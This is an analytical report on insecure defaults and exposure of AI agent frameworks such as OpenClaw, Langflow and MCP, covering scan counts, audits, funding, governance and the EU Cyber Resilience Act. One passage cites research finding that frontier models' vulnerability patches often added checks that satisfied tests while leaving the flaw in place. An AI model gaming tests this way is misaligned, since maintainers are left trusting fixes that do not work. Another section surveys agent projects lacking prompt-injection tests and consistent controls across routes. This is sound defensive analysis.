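The internet-scanning company Censys tracked four widely used business products from January 2024 to May 2026. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* that the share of exposed servers running each product's oldest group of versions changed by about one percentage point or less. The owners of those servers have probably abandoned them. Versions of intermediate age lost share, including one from 2021 that fell by 52.9 points, according to Hinton (2026) in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers*.

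Jenkins, an open-source program for automating software builds, is the closest of the four to an agent framework. Between 5% and 9% of exposed Jenkins servers upgraded each month, and vulnerability disclosures barely changed that rate. If every server were equally likely to upgrade, it would take seven to fourteen months for half of them to upgrade even once. Reaching a safe version takes longer, because an upgrade may stop short of one and some servers never upgrade.

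Owners can act faster, as they did with Cleo, a commercial file-transfer product. Only 1.9% of its servers were upgraded in a typical month until the company disclosed a critical flaw in late 2024, when the rate rose to 38.4%. By January 2025, after a second fix and reports of attacks, 63% had moved to a newer version. Cleo's paying customers presumably had a contract and someone responsible for the server, while a person who tried an agent on a rented machine one weekend may have neither. *Internet exposure of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow* (Geller, 2026) concludes that, across all the infrastructure in the Censys report, disclosures and hacking campaigns did little to reduce what stays online.

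### Why OpenClaw totals range from 28,000 to 500,000

OpenClaw's first version with a control panel came out on January 5, 2026. Censys found two exposed panels six days later. Scans differ on how many panels were exposed after that.

Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* searched for web pages titled with either of the project's two earlier names. The security-rating company Bitsight scanned the internet daily with a probe built for OpenClaw's usual port, the numbered channel on which a program listens. Cruz reports the results in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*. In *Beyond the Hype*, Bitsight's competitor SecurityScorecard recognized copies mainly by the small icon that the control panel sends to the browser.

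Later figures were obtained less directly. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks ran a Censys search during a VentureBeat interview. The security blog CyberDesserts (2026), in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, published its own Censys search with the exact search terms. Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, and Sabin (2026), in *Companies are building with AI*, reported newer totals from the scanning companies.

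| Reported by | Date (2026) | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | January 31 | 21,639 | Pages titled with the two older names |
| Cruz | January 27 to February 8 | over 30,000 | Different copies seen on any day, usual port only |
| SecurityScorecard | February 9 | 28,663 | Internet addresses |
| SecurityScorecard | February 9 | 40,214 | Copies at those addresses |
| Constantinescu | February 12 | over 135,000 | Internet-facing copies |
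| VentureBeat | March 24 | almost 500,000 | Maor's live Censys search |
| CyberDesserts | March 31 | 63,070 | Copies Censys had just confirmed on four ports |
| Pogorelec | April 7 | 85,478 | Control panels, by Censys |
| Sabin | July | over 54,000 | Control panels, by Censys |

Some of the spread in the counts is real growth. Bitsight saw the number of copies rise 177% between January 27 and 28. But much of it comes from differences in method. One address can host several copies, which is why SecurityScorecard had two totals on the same day. Bitsight's total includes every copy it saw in thirteen days, even those that people had since switched off. The Censys search of January 31 left out pages with the new name OpenClaw, which had begun to appear the day before.

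The 500,000 figure is the least reliable. Maor said the number had almost doubled from 230,000 in a week. Two weeks later Censys, whose data he had searched, put the number of exposed control panels at 85,478. His search probably matched other things, but VentureBeat doesn't give the search terms, so nobody can repeat it. Bitsight's researchers found that a map circulated online in January as showing OpenClaw's spread actually showed terrorist incidents between 1970 and 2015.

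These differences affect claims that exposure has fallen. CyberDesserts compared its figure of 63,070 with the February figure of 135,000 and reported a drop of about 53%, which it credited partly to public warnings. But the two figures came from different companies, and Censys's count a week later was a third higher than CyberDesserts's. The fall from 85,478 in April to about 54,000 in July is better evidence because Censys produced both figures, though its search terms may have changed in between.

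Even a real fall could have several causes. Some owners will have updated and closed the panel to outsiders, while others lost interest and deleted the program. CyberDesserts adds that closing the port removes an installation from the scan but does not change what the agent may do or which skills it has loaded.

### 12,812 out of 28,663

On February 9, 2026, SecurityScorecard said that 12,812 exposed copies were open to remote code execution, equal to 44.7% of 28,663 addresses. Fixes for all three flaws behind the claim had been available since January 29, so nearly half of the owners of exposed copies apparently hadn't updated after eleven days.

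The percentage depends on which total is used. If the 12,812 are copies, as SecurityScorecard's wording suggests, they should be compared with the 40,214 copies, which gives 31.9%. News reports, including SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026), gave 63%, which neither total produces.

SecurityScorecard's page titles suggest a slower uptake of fixes than any of these. Of 23,505 active control panels, 18,328 (78%) still had one of the older names. The maintainers introduced the new name at about the same time as the fixes, so most of those copies probably lacked the fixes. The company presumably used a further test to arrive at 12,812, but it doesn't describe one.

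An updated version of SecurityScorecard's post gives 42,900 addresses and 15,200 vulnerable copies, or 35.4%. The share fell while the number of vulnerable copies rose by about 2,400. This would happen if newcomers mostly installed a fixed version while few owners of old copies updated, so a falling percentage doesn't show that existing users are patching. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* quotes its researcher Jeremy Turner, who found the trend unusual because exposure to a vulnerability normally shrinks after the first scan, but here new users arrived faster than old ones patched.

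Running a vulnerable version also did not mean that any stranger could take over the machine. The best known of the three flaws, CVE-2026-25253, required the owner to open a malicious link, and it worked equally well against copies that no scan could see. The other two were in the Mac app and the Docker sandbox, which many of the exposed copies may not have used. Censys found that most of the panels it reached still required a token.

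SecurityScorecard blamed the exposure on OpenClaw's defaults, saying the program accepted connections from every network "out of the box." An unofficial reply on GitHub, *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)*, objects that this was true of the Docker configuration but not of an ordinary installation, which accepted only local connections. Censys agrees about the ordinary installation. The reply concedes that older copies may have been more permissive, and most of the exposed copies were older.

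The 44.7% also includes an unknown number of test copies and decoys. People were trying OpenClaw on cheap rented servers and then deleting it, and a test copy with no email account attached has little to steal. SecurityScorecard says its results "aren't test instances or honeypots" (decoys), but it describes no check for them. Honeypots are common enough to matter. *Gotta catch 'em all* (2021), a study of how to recognize them, detected 21,855 on the internet by probing each suspect in several stages. Bitsight quotes researchers who had put one on OpenClaw's port, where attackers reached it within minutes.

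SecurityScorecard's figures for earlier breaches don't help identify victims. The number of copies it linked to past breaches rose from 549 to 53,300 between versions of the post, which is more than its own total of addresses. The company says such a link means that the organization hosting the copy has appeared in breach records before, so a customer of a large cloud company could be counted because of an incident unrelated to OpenClaw.

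### Langflow's exposure keeps growing

Cybersecurity Dive reports that Censys detected 169% more Langflow servers over the nine months to mid-2026. By then, Langflow had accumulated 18 vulnerabilities since 2024. eSecurity Planet's *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* also lists Langflow among the fast-growing tools with flaws in CISA's KEV catalog. People kept adding servers despite these flaws, and each server started with automatic login unless the operator had turned it off.

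The summer scan predates version 1.13, so it can't show how many operators have accepted the new login. Nearly every server it covered had the four flaws that IBM published in October, and the upgrade they needed didn't exist yet.

The workflow builder n8n, which also stores the keys to its users' other services, gives an idea of how long such upgrades take. In July, Censys could read the version of 89% of the 113,926 exposed n8n servers. About 76% of those ran a release with at least one critical flaw from the previous half year, and the median server was 103 releases, or about four months, behind. Censys inferred the flaws from version numbers, and some of them need particular settings, but leaving those out hardly changed the result. If Langflow's operators upgrade at a similar pace, many servers will still log visitors in automatically well into 2027.

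### What happened after MongoDB, Redis and Ray changed

Older server software went through the same change long enough ago to have an aftermath.

By default, the database MongoDB used to accept connections from any network without a password. Its makers restricted the default to local connections in the official Linux packages with version 2.6 in 2014, and in all other copies with version 3.6 in 2017. In July 2015, John Matherly, the founder of the search engine Shodan, counted almost 30,000 databases that anyone could open. In December he found about 35,000, many of them running versions with the safer default, so their operators had opened them to the internet on purpose. Criminals began wiping such databases and demanding ransoms, hitting more than 27,000 within days in January 2017. ZDNet reported 22,900 ransomed databases in 2020.

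By early 2026, the security company Flare had found about 3,100 MongoDB servers without access control among the more than 200,000 it could reach. The number had fallen to roughly a tenth of the 2015 figure over about a decade, although the two scans used different methods. The changed default probably explains part of the decline, since new servers were closed by default, but the ransom attacks also gave owners of old servers a strong reason to secure them.

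The outcome was worse for Redis, which keeps data in memory for fast access. Since version 3.2, released in 2016, a copy with neither a password nor a chosen network address answers only programs on the same machine and sends everyone else an explanation. The scanning company BinaryEdge had counted about 35,000 Redis servers without a password in 2015. Censys counted about 39,000 in 2022, and the security company Wiz counted about 60,000 in October 2025, out of about 330,000 exposed servers. One reason is that the official Docker image turns this protection off so that other containers can connect. If an operator then publishes the port, Redis accepts outside connections without a password, as it did before version 3.2. OpenClaw's container images accept network connections for a similar reason, so Redis is the more worrying precedent for it.

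Ray, a framework for spreading AI work across many computers, shows how users can be harmed when a company disputes a security report before acting on it. In November 2023 researchers disclosed CVE-2023-48022, which let anyone who could reach Ray's control interface run code. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed that this was a vulnerability because it had designed Ray for closed networks and deliberately left out a login. Many vulnerability scanners skip disputed entries, so some operators never got an alert. In March 2024 Oligo Security reported that attackers were using the flaw on thousands of exposed servers to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

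Ray 2.52 added token authentication in November 2025, two years after the disclosure, but left it off by default. That month, Oligo counted more than 230,000 exposed Ray servers. The installed base had grown during the dispute, though nobody had excluded decoy servers from the count, and it came too early to measure the effect of the new login. Anyscale's position was coherent, and OpenClaw's maintainers make a similar argument about their single trusted owner, but stating where software should run has no effect on people who run it elsewhere.

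### Ways to move existing users

Maintainers who change a default have to decide what happens to a setup that relied on the old one.

Maintainers can make the program refuse to run unsafely. Since late January 2026, OpenClaw's gateway has required a token or password to start on a network address, and Langflow 1.13 requires an administrator password to start. Users will notice if the program doesn't start. Redis takes a less disruptive approach. In an unsafe configuration, it still starts but rejects outside connections, so local programs keep working.

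How well a refusal works depends on the easiest way around it. Cruz took the steps an impatient OpenClaw user might take to reach the panel from anywhere. The panel first rejected the connection because it wasn't encrypted, and the error message named the setting that would relax the check. It then demanded a password or token, and accepted the single letter "a." A program that generates a long token itself, as OpenClaw's setup wizard does, makes a weak choice like this less likely. The refusal also doesn't protect people who install an old version. Bitsight saw the number of Moltbot copies keep rising after OpenClaw replaced it, and could not explain why. Outdated tutorials and hosting templates are a likely cause, since SecurityScorecard found the exposed copies concentrated at a few hosting companies.

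A forced migration goes further than a new default because it overrides the owner's choice. Langflow did this for webhooks when it began ignoring the old exemption. Forced migration protects people who chose a setting years ago and forgot it, whom a new default misses. It also breaks setups whose owners had good reasons for them, and a few bad experiences can teach users to put off every update. OpenClaw's maintainers reduced that disruption for Telegram with a command that converts old lists of permitted people. Conversion suits changes like this, where the program can work out the safe equivalent of the old setting, but not cases where it would have to guess which strangers an operator meant to let in.

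Warnings are the weakest method, though maintainers like them because they disrupt nobody. OpenClaw's installer displays warnings that Cruz calls dire and correct, yet tens of thousands of people clicked past them and put the panel on the internet. A warning in a log file is weaker still, since the owner of an abandoned server doesn't read the log. Cleo's customers did respond to warnings, but those concerned a specific critical flaw and, later, actual attacks.

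Maintainers can also keep the old behavior behind a compatibility setting and announce when they will remove it, which gives other developers time to adapt. The MCP maintainers guarantee at least twelve months but set no final date. Langflow's developers announced that they would remove the API key waiver in version 1.6, but the setting still exists in 1.13. This gave operators who had prepared for 1.6 a reason to ignore the next deadline.

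The Redis method seems the best of these for adding a missing login to a program that runs on one machine. It interrupts only the owners whose copies strangers can reach, and they are the ones who need the change. It has to apply inside containers as well, and the program should generate the password. A compatibility setting makes sense for a protocol, if the maintainers keep to the date they set. None of the methods affects a copy that nobody updates. VentureBeat notes that OpenClaw has no central way to patch or shut down copies across a company, so administrators have to find and update each copy individually.

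## Audits, foundations and funding as remedies

To change a default, someone has to decide to break existing setups, write the new version and help users upgrade. Open-source maintainers often do this in their spare time. Companies and foundations now offer them audits, paid staff and training. Such help can fix hundreds of individual bugs and still leave insecure settings in place, so changes to a project's defaults or design matter most.

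### Patch the Planet

On June 22, 2026, OpenAI announced Patch the Planet, a program in which engineers from the security company Trail of Bits use OpenAI's models to search open-source projects for vulnerabilities and help the maintainers fix them. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), the engineers first ask the maintainers where they want help. They reproduce the evidence for each finding, compare it with the project's documentation and threat model (its account of expected attacks), remove duplicates and correct the severity rating. They write patches and tests for confirmed flaws. The maintainers decide which patches to accept and how to disclose the flaws.

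In the first week the engineers worked on 19 projects, including curl, Python and the programming language Go. They submitted 64 pull requests and filed 51 issues, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet*. Maintainers had merged 37 patches and closed 19 of the issues with a fix. These figures leave out flaws that the engineers reported privately.

The engineers added an automatic check of the scripts that build and test python.org, and fixed everything it flagged. The check can also catch similar mistakes in later changes. Most of the published examples are repairs, tests and release tools, and none is a safer default setting. Mature projects such as curl may have fewer insecure defaults to change than a young agent framework.

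The backlog has grown since. By early November, Trail of Bits had reported 2,055 issues in 72 codebases. Maintainers had merged patches for 472 of them (23%), and 207 more patches were awaiting a decision. Although the program was designed to deliver patches, the other 1,376 issues (67%) had none. The company calls finding bugs "now the easy part," and says the harder work is confirming them, rating them, and writing patches that maintainers will accept.

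An audit also goes out of date quickly. Trail of Bits quotes a maintainer who had paid attention to security for some time and whose project had been audited the year before. Many people had also run AI tools on the code, but the engineers found nine new vulnerabilities in four days. Trail of Bits chose this comment for a page that recruits projects, but it is consistent with AISLE's discovery of old flaws in OpenSSL.

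Anthropic leaves more of the checking to maintainers. Its OSS Scanner sends AI-written vulnerability reports that no person has reviewed, though only to projects that sign up, according to *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026). A project with paid staff may prefer early reports to polished ones, but a volunteer who signs up has to do the sorting that Trail of Bits' engineers do in the other program.

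AI tools also write some of the patches, and researchers disagree about their quality. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to repair six serious vulnerabilities. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change the program's behavior. Few patches met this standard. The models often repaired only part of the vulnerable code, or added a check that satisfied the tests but left the cause in place. Trail of Bits responded that this benchmark misrepresents AI patching, and published data from its own consulting and from Patch the Planet. Both sides have commercial interests in security. But Mierczuk and colleagues recommend oversight by engineers who know the code, and Patch the Planet provides this oversight.

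Some patches leave the cause of a vulnerability in place. In 2025, Langflow's developers required a login for the component check that ran submitted code, but the check still ran the code.

### The OpenClaw audit

Trail of Bits also audited OpenClaw under the program. OpenClaw published a recap, *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit Through OpenAI's Patch the Planet Initiative*, in September 2026. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-written summary of the recap, reports 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, of which 2 were high severity, 16 medium, 6 low and none critical. About a third of the flaws in OpenClawBench, which covers advisories up to May, were high or critical. The lower share in the audit suggests that earlier researchers had already found many of the worst flaws, though different people rated the two sets.

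ClawBeat lists several recurring causes. OpenClaw version 2026.8.1, one of the two releases that contain the audit fixes, changed permission handling in ways that closely match those causes. The right-hand column of this table comes from the release notes, OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*.

| Recurring cause | Related change in version 2026.8.1 |
|---|---|
| Permissions did not carry over when one request led to several steps | Scheduled and delegated work keeps the policy it started with |
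| The program used several internal names for the same thing | A ban on a tool also covers the tool's other names |
| The program checked one thing, then acted on another | Before running an approved script, OpenClaw checks that its contents haven't changed |
| Long-running tasks could keep access after the owner withdrew it | Removing a device ends its old access |

These are changes to the design, because they apply to whole classes of requests and not only to the 24 reported flaws. The match doesn't prove that the audit caused them, since OpenClaw's maintainers had been working on command approvals earlier in the year and had announced an optional mode in which the program reviews low-risk commands itself.

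The Trail of Bits audit supports the conclusion of Suwansathit and colleagues, who blamed many earlier OpenClaw flaws on checks scattered across the program. CertiK had agreed with them but relied largely on the same advisories, whereas the audit found new flaws.

The maintainers also put the audit fixes into version 2026.7.33, part of a new line of releases that they support for longer, so owners can get the fixes without moving to the August version. Langflow's operators did not have that option in October, when only version 1.13 fixed the four new flaws.

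The defaults changed much less. In version 2026.8.1, an owner can limit each session to reading, to a guarded mode or to a workspace, or give it full access. Existing sessions without such a setting keep their old permissions. The new roles for teams are optional, and OpenClaw still shipped with its sandbox turned off. A new default makes pairing more convenient by letting OpenClaw approve a machine on a private network after verifying its identity through SSH, the usual system for logging in to remote computers. Owners who want to approve every machine themselves have to turn this off.

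An audit of this kind is unlikely to change a default that the maintainers chose deliberately. Trail of Bits' engineers compare findings with the project's own threat model to filter out false alarms. Under OpenClaw's trust model, running commands without approval is intended behavior, so a report about it would probably count as a false alarm. This filtering makes the reports more useful to maintainers, but it also means the engineers don't examine the trust model unless someone asks them to.

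Owners may also struggle to find out what the defaults are. OpenClaw's security program page lists several protections under "Secure by Default," including a rule that the agent must ask before running a command outside an approved list. The May 2026 documentation describes the opposite default. The maintainers may have loosened the default after writing the program page, but an owner who relied on that page would expect a protection that isn't there.

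### Safeguards that 157 agent projects lacked

Checks that cover one route and miss another are a problem well beyond OpenClaw. In 152 of the 157 open-source agent projects that Dai and colleagues reviewed, the agent could do similar things by several routes, such as a shell command, a file tool or an add-on, and a control on one route might not cover the others. In 123 projects, the reviewers saw a risk that an action checked in interactive use could go unchecked in another mode, such as an automatic one. They treated these as situations for maintainers to examine, not as confirmed vulnerabilities.

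The researchers also calculated what percentage of the projects with each risk lacked the safeguard most directly suited to it.

| Safeguard | Affected projects without it |
|---|---|
| Tests for prompt injection and similar attacks | 97.8% |
| Evaluations of how the agent behaves over a task, or simulated attacks | 52.4% |
| Tests of security boundaries | 39.7% |
| Protection of passwords and keys from tools and logs | 36.1% |
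| Rules on which actions the agent may take | 34.6% |
| Sandbox for shell commands | 30.4% |
| Sandbox for file access | 30.1% |
| Explicit registration of MCP servers and plugins | 27.1% |
| Limits on the websites a browser agent may use | 26.9% |

The first percentage corresponds to 44 of the 45 projects in which text from strangers could influence the agent's actions. The maintainers of those 44 had no automatic way to notice if a change made the agent easier to manipulate.

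Dai and colleagues found projects by searching GitHub for terms such as "AI agent" and following curated lists and related repositories. They kept projects that used a language model, could run, and let the model act on something outside itself. They then read the code, settings, documentation and tests, using a language model to help find candidate evidence, which they checked by hand. They did not measure how often two reviewers would classify a project the same way, so small differences between the percentages mean little. They also could not see protections outside the repository, such as those in a company's hosted service.

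The study's examples include two coding agents from wealthy companies, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex. Gemini CLI can act through a command line, files, a browser and MCP servers, so funding evidently does not prevent the problem of an agent having several ways to take the same action. The study does not compare funded projects with volunteer ones.

Dai and colleagues recommend attaching each control to what it protects, such as a password or a folder, so that it applies whichever route the agent takes. They also recommend writing a test for each dangerous route, which would fail if someone removed the protection. Such tests would help an audit's improvements last, because a later developer could not undo them unnoticed. But tests can also preserve a mistake, as the one for OpenClaw's Telegram username matching did until the maintainers reversed it.

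### Removing code that outsiders can reach

Maintainers can shrink the attack surface, the parts of a program that an outsider can reach, instead of fixing bugs one at a time. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic used Claude for this on 25 open-source projects and flagged 493 issues. The security researcher Halvar Flake commented, "Attack surface reduction is the one thing that reliably works." *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) adds that the issues included silently disabled protections, and that some of the weaknesses led to fixes in OpenSSH, the standard SSH program on many servers.

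If audits look for protections that are off, maintainers don't have to find every bug, since a flaw in code that nobody can reach does little harm. This approach also comes closer to the causes of security debt than looking for coding mistakes. An auditor who checked which of Langflow's functions a stranger could reach in a new installation would have found both the open component check and the automatic login.

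OpenClaw's maintainers have cut the number of outside packages that the core program needs and moved functions into plugins. Such changes leave users with fewer features or more work. Moving the functions protects only people who don't install the plugins, as with LangChain's experimental package.

### Who can make a breaking change

An auditor can recommend a safer default, but someone else has to deal with the complaints that follow, and each project arranges this differently.

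| Project | Who can make a breaking change | Who then has to act | Possible conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | IBM, its owner | Operators, by upgrading | A login may put off new users |
| MCP | The protocol's maintainers | Developers of every client and server | Makers of clients benefit when many servers connect easily |
| OpenClaw | Peter Steinberger | Owners, by upgrading | His employer and other sponsors also offer agents |

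OpenClaw became a US nonprofit by the summer of 2026, some months after Steinberger promised a foundation on steipete.me, his personal site. In its announcement, OpenClaw described the new OpenClaw Foundation as a neutral steward like those behind Linux and Apache. The foundation's job is to provide governance and stable funding and to pay staff, and its first full-time employees were six engineers and four people in operations. OpenClaw also wrote that "Peter keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones," so Steinberger still decides what the program does by default.

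Steinberger can break something in OpenClaw without a committee's agreement, which lets the project change quickly. It also means that how safe the software is for everyone depends on his view of it, and he sees it as a tool for a single trusted owner. He leads a team called Claw Labs at OpenAI, a major donor to the foundation. OpenAI has committed to keeping the project open and independent.

Several other sponsors offer agents built on OpenClaw. NVIDIA's NemoClaw installs it together with OpenShell, a secure environment for running it. Microsoft built its Scout agents on OpenClaw's code and advertises their security controls for companies. These products would lose an advantage if OpenClaw had equally strong protections by default. This doesn't show that any sponsor has opposed a safer default, and sponsors also have a reason to want one, because flaws in OpenClaw can end up in their own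 products. The University of Michigan, which OpenClaw described as its largest donor, has no comparable product.

Sponsors also represent some users better than others. Atlassian and other companies pressed for better auditing, clearer separation between identities, and safer handling of passwords, which matter most to organizations. A person running OpenClaw on a laptop has no sponsor and would gain more from an approval prompt or a sandbox that is on by default.

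Sponsors did help change the checks that ClawHub runs on skills by default. These now use VirusTotal's engines, NVIDIA's SkillSpector and, more recently, a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent. The tools were easy to add because the checks inconvenience publishers and don't change existing installations. The same companies would find it much harder to add a sandbox to every copy of OpenClaw.

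Control of MCP is spread more widely. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, hosts the protocol, and the protocol's maintainers write its revisions, which take effect only if the makers of popular clients adopt them. Authorization is still optional, and many of those companies have a reason to accept servers without a login because they sell agents, which become more useful as more servers connect to them. The foundation makes it harder for one company to shape the standard around its own products, but it can't force anyone to adopt a safer version.

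According to OX Security, Anthropic refused its request for a safer way to start local servers. Even with neutral hosting, there was not yet an obvious place to settle such a dispute outside Anthropic, which designed the protocol.

Langflow has the simplest arrangement because IBM can change the program without persuading other companies. IBM turned login on by default less than four months after classifying automatic login as a critical vulnerability. But DataStax already owned Langflow when the project abandoned the first fix for the component check. A corporate owner can repay security debt, but it may not do so until attacks or its own vulnerability reports make waiting a bigger problem than complaints from users.

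### Maintainers' time and what funding adds

Steinberger wrote on the OpenClaw blog that most of the project's maintainers have day jobs, and that they still take calls at odd hours when a serious report arrives. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, maintainer Josh Lehman says some contributors submitted hundreds of pull requests each, using automated systems to search the project for problems. Others copied existing pull requests to collect badges for merged work, which the maintainers had treated as a sign of trust. Reviewers therefore had to check who had written a change as well as what it did.

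A project can do more of this checking with more people. The OpenClaw Foundation's staff help, and Tencent and the software company Red Hat have assigned maintainers to OpenClaw. According to its security program page, OpenClaw aims to answer critical reports within 24 hours, fix critical flaws within seven days and fix high-severity flaws within 30 days. Volunteers alone could hardly meet these targets while receiving twelve reports a day.

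Additional staff time doesn't settle the argument over defaults, because salaried maintainers receive the same complaints as volunteers. Users complained when the maintainers tightened restrictions on the agent's workspace, but looser restrictions risked security incidents. Steinberger describes this as a hard balance between convenience and a default that is "safe enough."

OpenClaw also took part in the fourth session of the GitHub Secure Open Source Fund, which combines money with security training. Its sponsors include Microsoft, Stripe and 1Password. The participants say they learned about security practices and met maintainers with similar problems. Lehman says the training taught him what to ask his AI agents to do. This is useful for an overworked team, but the maintainers don't credit the fund with any specific change to OpenClaw's defaults. Their account comes from GitHub, which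 runs the fund and has a reason to present it well.

Funding might do more to make defaults safer if it also paid for reducing the disruption that changing them causes. After troubled releases in April 2026, OpenClaw introduced atomic updates, which either install completely or leave the old version working. Jason Sy, one of the foundation's engineers, explained the change on the project's blog. Owners who trust an update not to break their agent have less reason to postpone it, so a safer default can reach more of them. A funder could pay for similar work elsewhere, such as commands that convert old settings or support for locked-out operators. Both could have helped Langflow's users when version 1.13 hid the password to their old accounts.

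### What security scores measure

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes two tools for judging projects. Its Scorecard automatically rates a repository from 0 to 10 on practices such as reviewing code before merging it and keeping outside packages up to date. Its Baseline lists minimum security practices, with stricter requirements for projects that have more users. Both mainly cover how people develop software, so a project could review every change and sign every release but still let any visitor in as an administrator, as Langflow did until October 2026.

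Such scores are still useful for other risks. A project that protects its release process makes it harder for an attacker to slip malicious code into an update, whatever its defaults are. But a company choosing an agent framework also has to install it with its default settings and check who can connect, what the agent may run, and whether it asks first.

It is hard to test whether funding makes projects safer. Programs choose important or popular projects, which attract more researchers, so funded projects would probably have more advisories even if the money had no effect. Audits also add advisories. OpenClaw's produced 27 private ones, which would make it look worse than a project that nobody audited. The number of days an insecure default stays in place is a fairer measure, since researchers' attention doesn't inflate it. By that measure, OpenClaw's most important early changes came months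 before its audit or foundation existed. The maintainers blocked outsiders without a login from the gateway in January 2026 and began scanning ClawHub's skills in February.

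## What law and official catalogs require

Audits and grants help maintainers who already want to change a default, but the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, will require some maintainers to do so. It covers software and hardware supplied commercially in the EU that can connect to a device or network. Most of its rules apply from December 11, 2027. CISA's KEV catalog is narrower. It lists vulnerabilities for US agencies to patch but doesn't set rules for how software makers build their products.

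### What manufacturers must ship

Most duties fall on the manufacturer, meaning the person or company that develops a product and markets it under its own name, even free of charge. A manufacturer must assess a product's security risks and, where they apply, meet the requirements in the Act's first annex. Several of these match the failures in the five cases. A product must:

- have a "secure by default configuration," unless a business customer agrees otherwise for a tailor-made product;
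- contain no known exploitable vulnerabilities at release;
- keep out unauthorized users, for example with a login;
- expose as little as possible to outsiders;
- install security updates automatically where that is suitable, with an easy way to opt out.

The Act doesn't define a secure default. A manufacturer may also decide that a requirement doesn't apply to its product if it justifies this in the technical documentation. Under the recitals, introductory passages that guide how courts read the Act, the manufacturer should then address the risk in another way, such as limiting the product to trusted environments or warning users. OpenClaw's maintainers could argue that a requirement doesn't apply because they assume a single trusted owner. But the risk assessment must also cover reasonably foreseeable use, including uses the manufacturer didn't intend. Tens of thousands of people have already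 put OpenClaw's control panel on the internet, so a manufacturer could hardly call that use unforeseeable.

The annex requires manufacturers to protect data and commands from manipulation that the user hasn't authorized. It doesn't mention prompt injection, but an authority could apply this requirement to instructions hidden in an email. No authority has yet had the chance to do so.

### Support after release

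Manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. In that time they must fix flaws "without delay," provide free security updates, publish information about fixed flaws and keep a list of the product's main components. The Act sets no specific deadline for fixes, but leaving Langflow's component check open to strangers for 19 months would be hard to defend.

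Manufacturers must also separate security updates from new features where this is technically feasible. They may fix only the newest version if users can move to it for free and without paying to adapt their hardware or software environment. Langflow 1.13 would be a difficult case because the free upgrade included the October fixes but also removed components that some operators used. The Act doesn't settle whether the work of rebuilding a flow counts as such a cost.

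Most manufacturers will assess their own products, but the Act requires stricter checks for listed categories such as password managers and operating systems. Agent frameworks aren't on the list, and the closest entry is general-purpose virtual assistants for smart homes. National authorities can fine a manufacturer that breaks the main rules up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

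### Reporting exploited flaws since September 2026

One duty is already in force. Since September 11, 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must follow a fixed schedule:

1. Within 24 hours, it sends an early warning.
2. Within 72 hours, it describes the flaw and any measures that users can take.
3. Within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available, it files a final report.

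The reports go through one platform to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Reports of severe incidents, such as an attacker inserting malicious code into a product, follow a similar schedule, but the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notice. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. If the manufacturer doesn't, the national team may. Few makers of downloadable open-source software know who their users are, so many will probably have to rely on public notices.

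The duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used the flaw without the system owner's permission. A researcher's demonstration isn't enough, so the LangChain flaws would not have triggered a report on the evidence so far. The attacks on Langflow could have triggered one if Langflow's owner counts as a manufacturer. The duty also covers products released before the Act takes full effect.

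### The dates have not moved

In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (February 2026), the industry association DIGITALEUROPE asked lawmakers to tie the Cyber Resilience Act's dates to the availability of technical standards. Manufacturers who follow an officially recognized standard can presume they comply with the requirements it covers, so if standards are late, they have to interpret the annex themselves. The first European standard supporting the Act came out on November 18, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

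Lawmakers have not granted the request. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* restated both dates in July 2026, and reporting began on schedule. The guidance itself is non-binding and, as cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) notes, changed no obligation. A pending proposal, summarized in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, would bring incident reports under several EU laws into a single system, but it does not address when the security requirements start.

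### Who counts as a manufacturer

Free software falls under the manufacturer rules only if someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity. According to the recitals, this includes charging a price, charging more for support than it costs to provide, using the software as a platform to sell other services, and requiring personal data for unrelated purposes. Donations that exceed the project's costs can also count, but not if the recipient doesn't intend to make a profit. Sponsorship by a manufacturer and regular releases don't make a project commercial by themselves.

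The Act creates a category between manufacturers and everyone else, called the open-source software steward. A steward is an organization, not an individual, that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use and keeps it viable. Foundations can be stewards, and so can companies that publish free software without monetizing it.

Stewards must write and document a security policy, encourage developers to report and fix vulnerabilities, and cooperate with authorities. They must also report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that they take part in development. They don't have to provide secure default settings, and authorities can't fine them for any breach of the Act.

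When stewards must start reporting is less clear. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes their duty alongside that of manufacturers, which began in September. But the article that extends reporting to stewards isn't among those that take effect early. Read literally, the Act doesn't require stewards to report until December 2027.

### A company, a foundation and a volunteer

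IBM owns Langflow, but ownership alone doesn't make it the manufacturer under the Act. If IBM monetizes Langflow, the secure-default rule will apply. If IBM sells another product that contains Langflow, it must secure that whole product, including Langflow. If it only publishes the code for others to use, it may be a steward.

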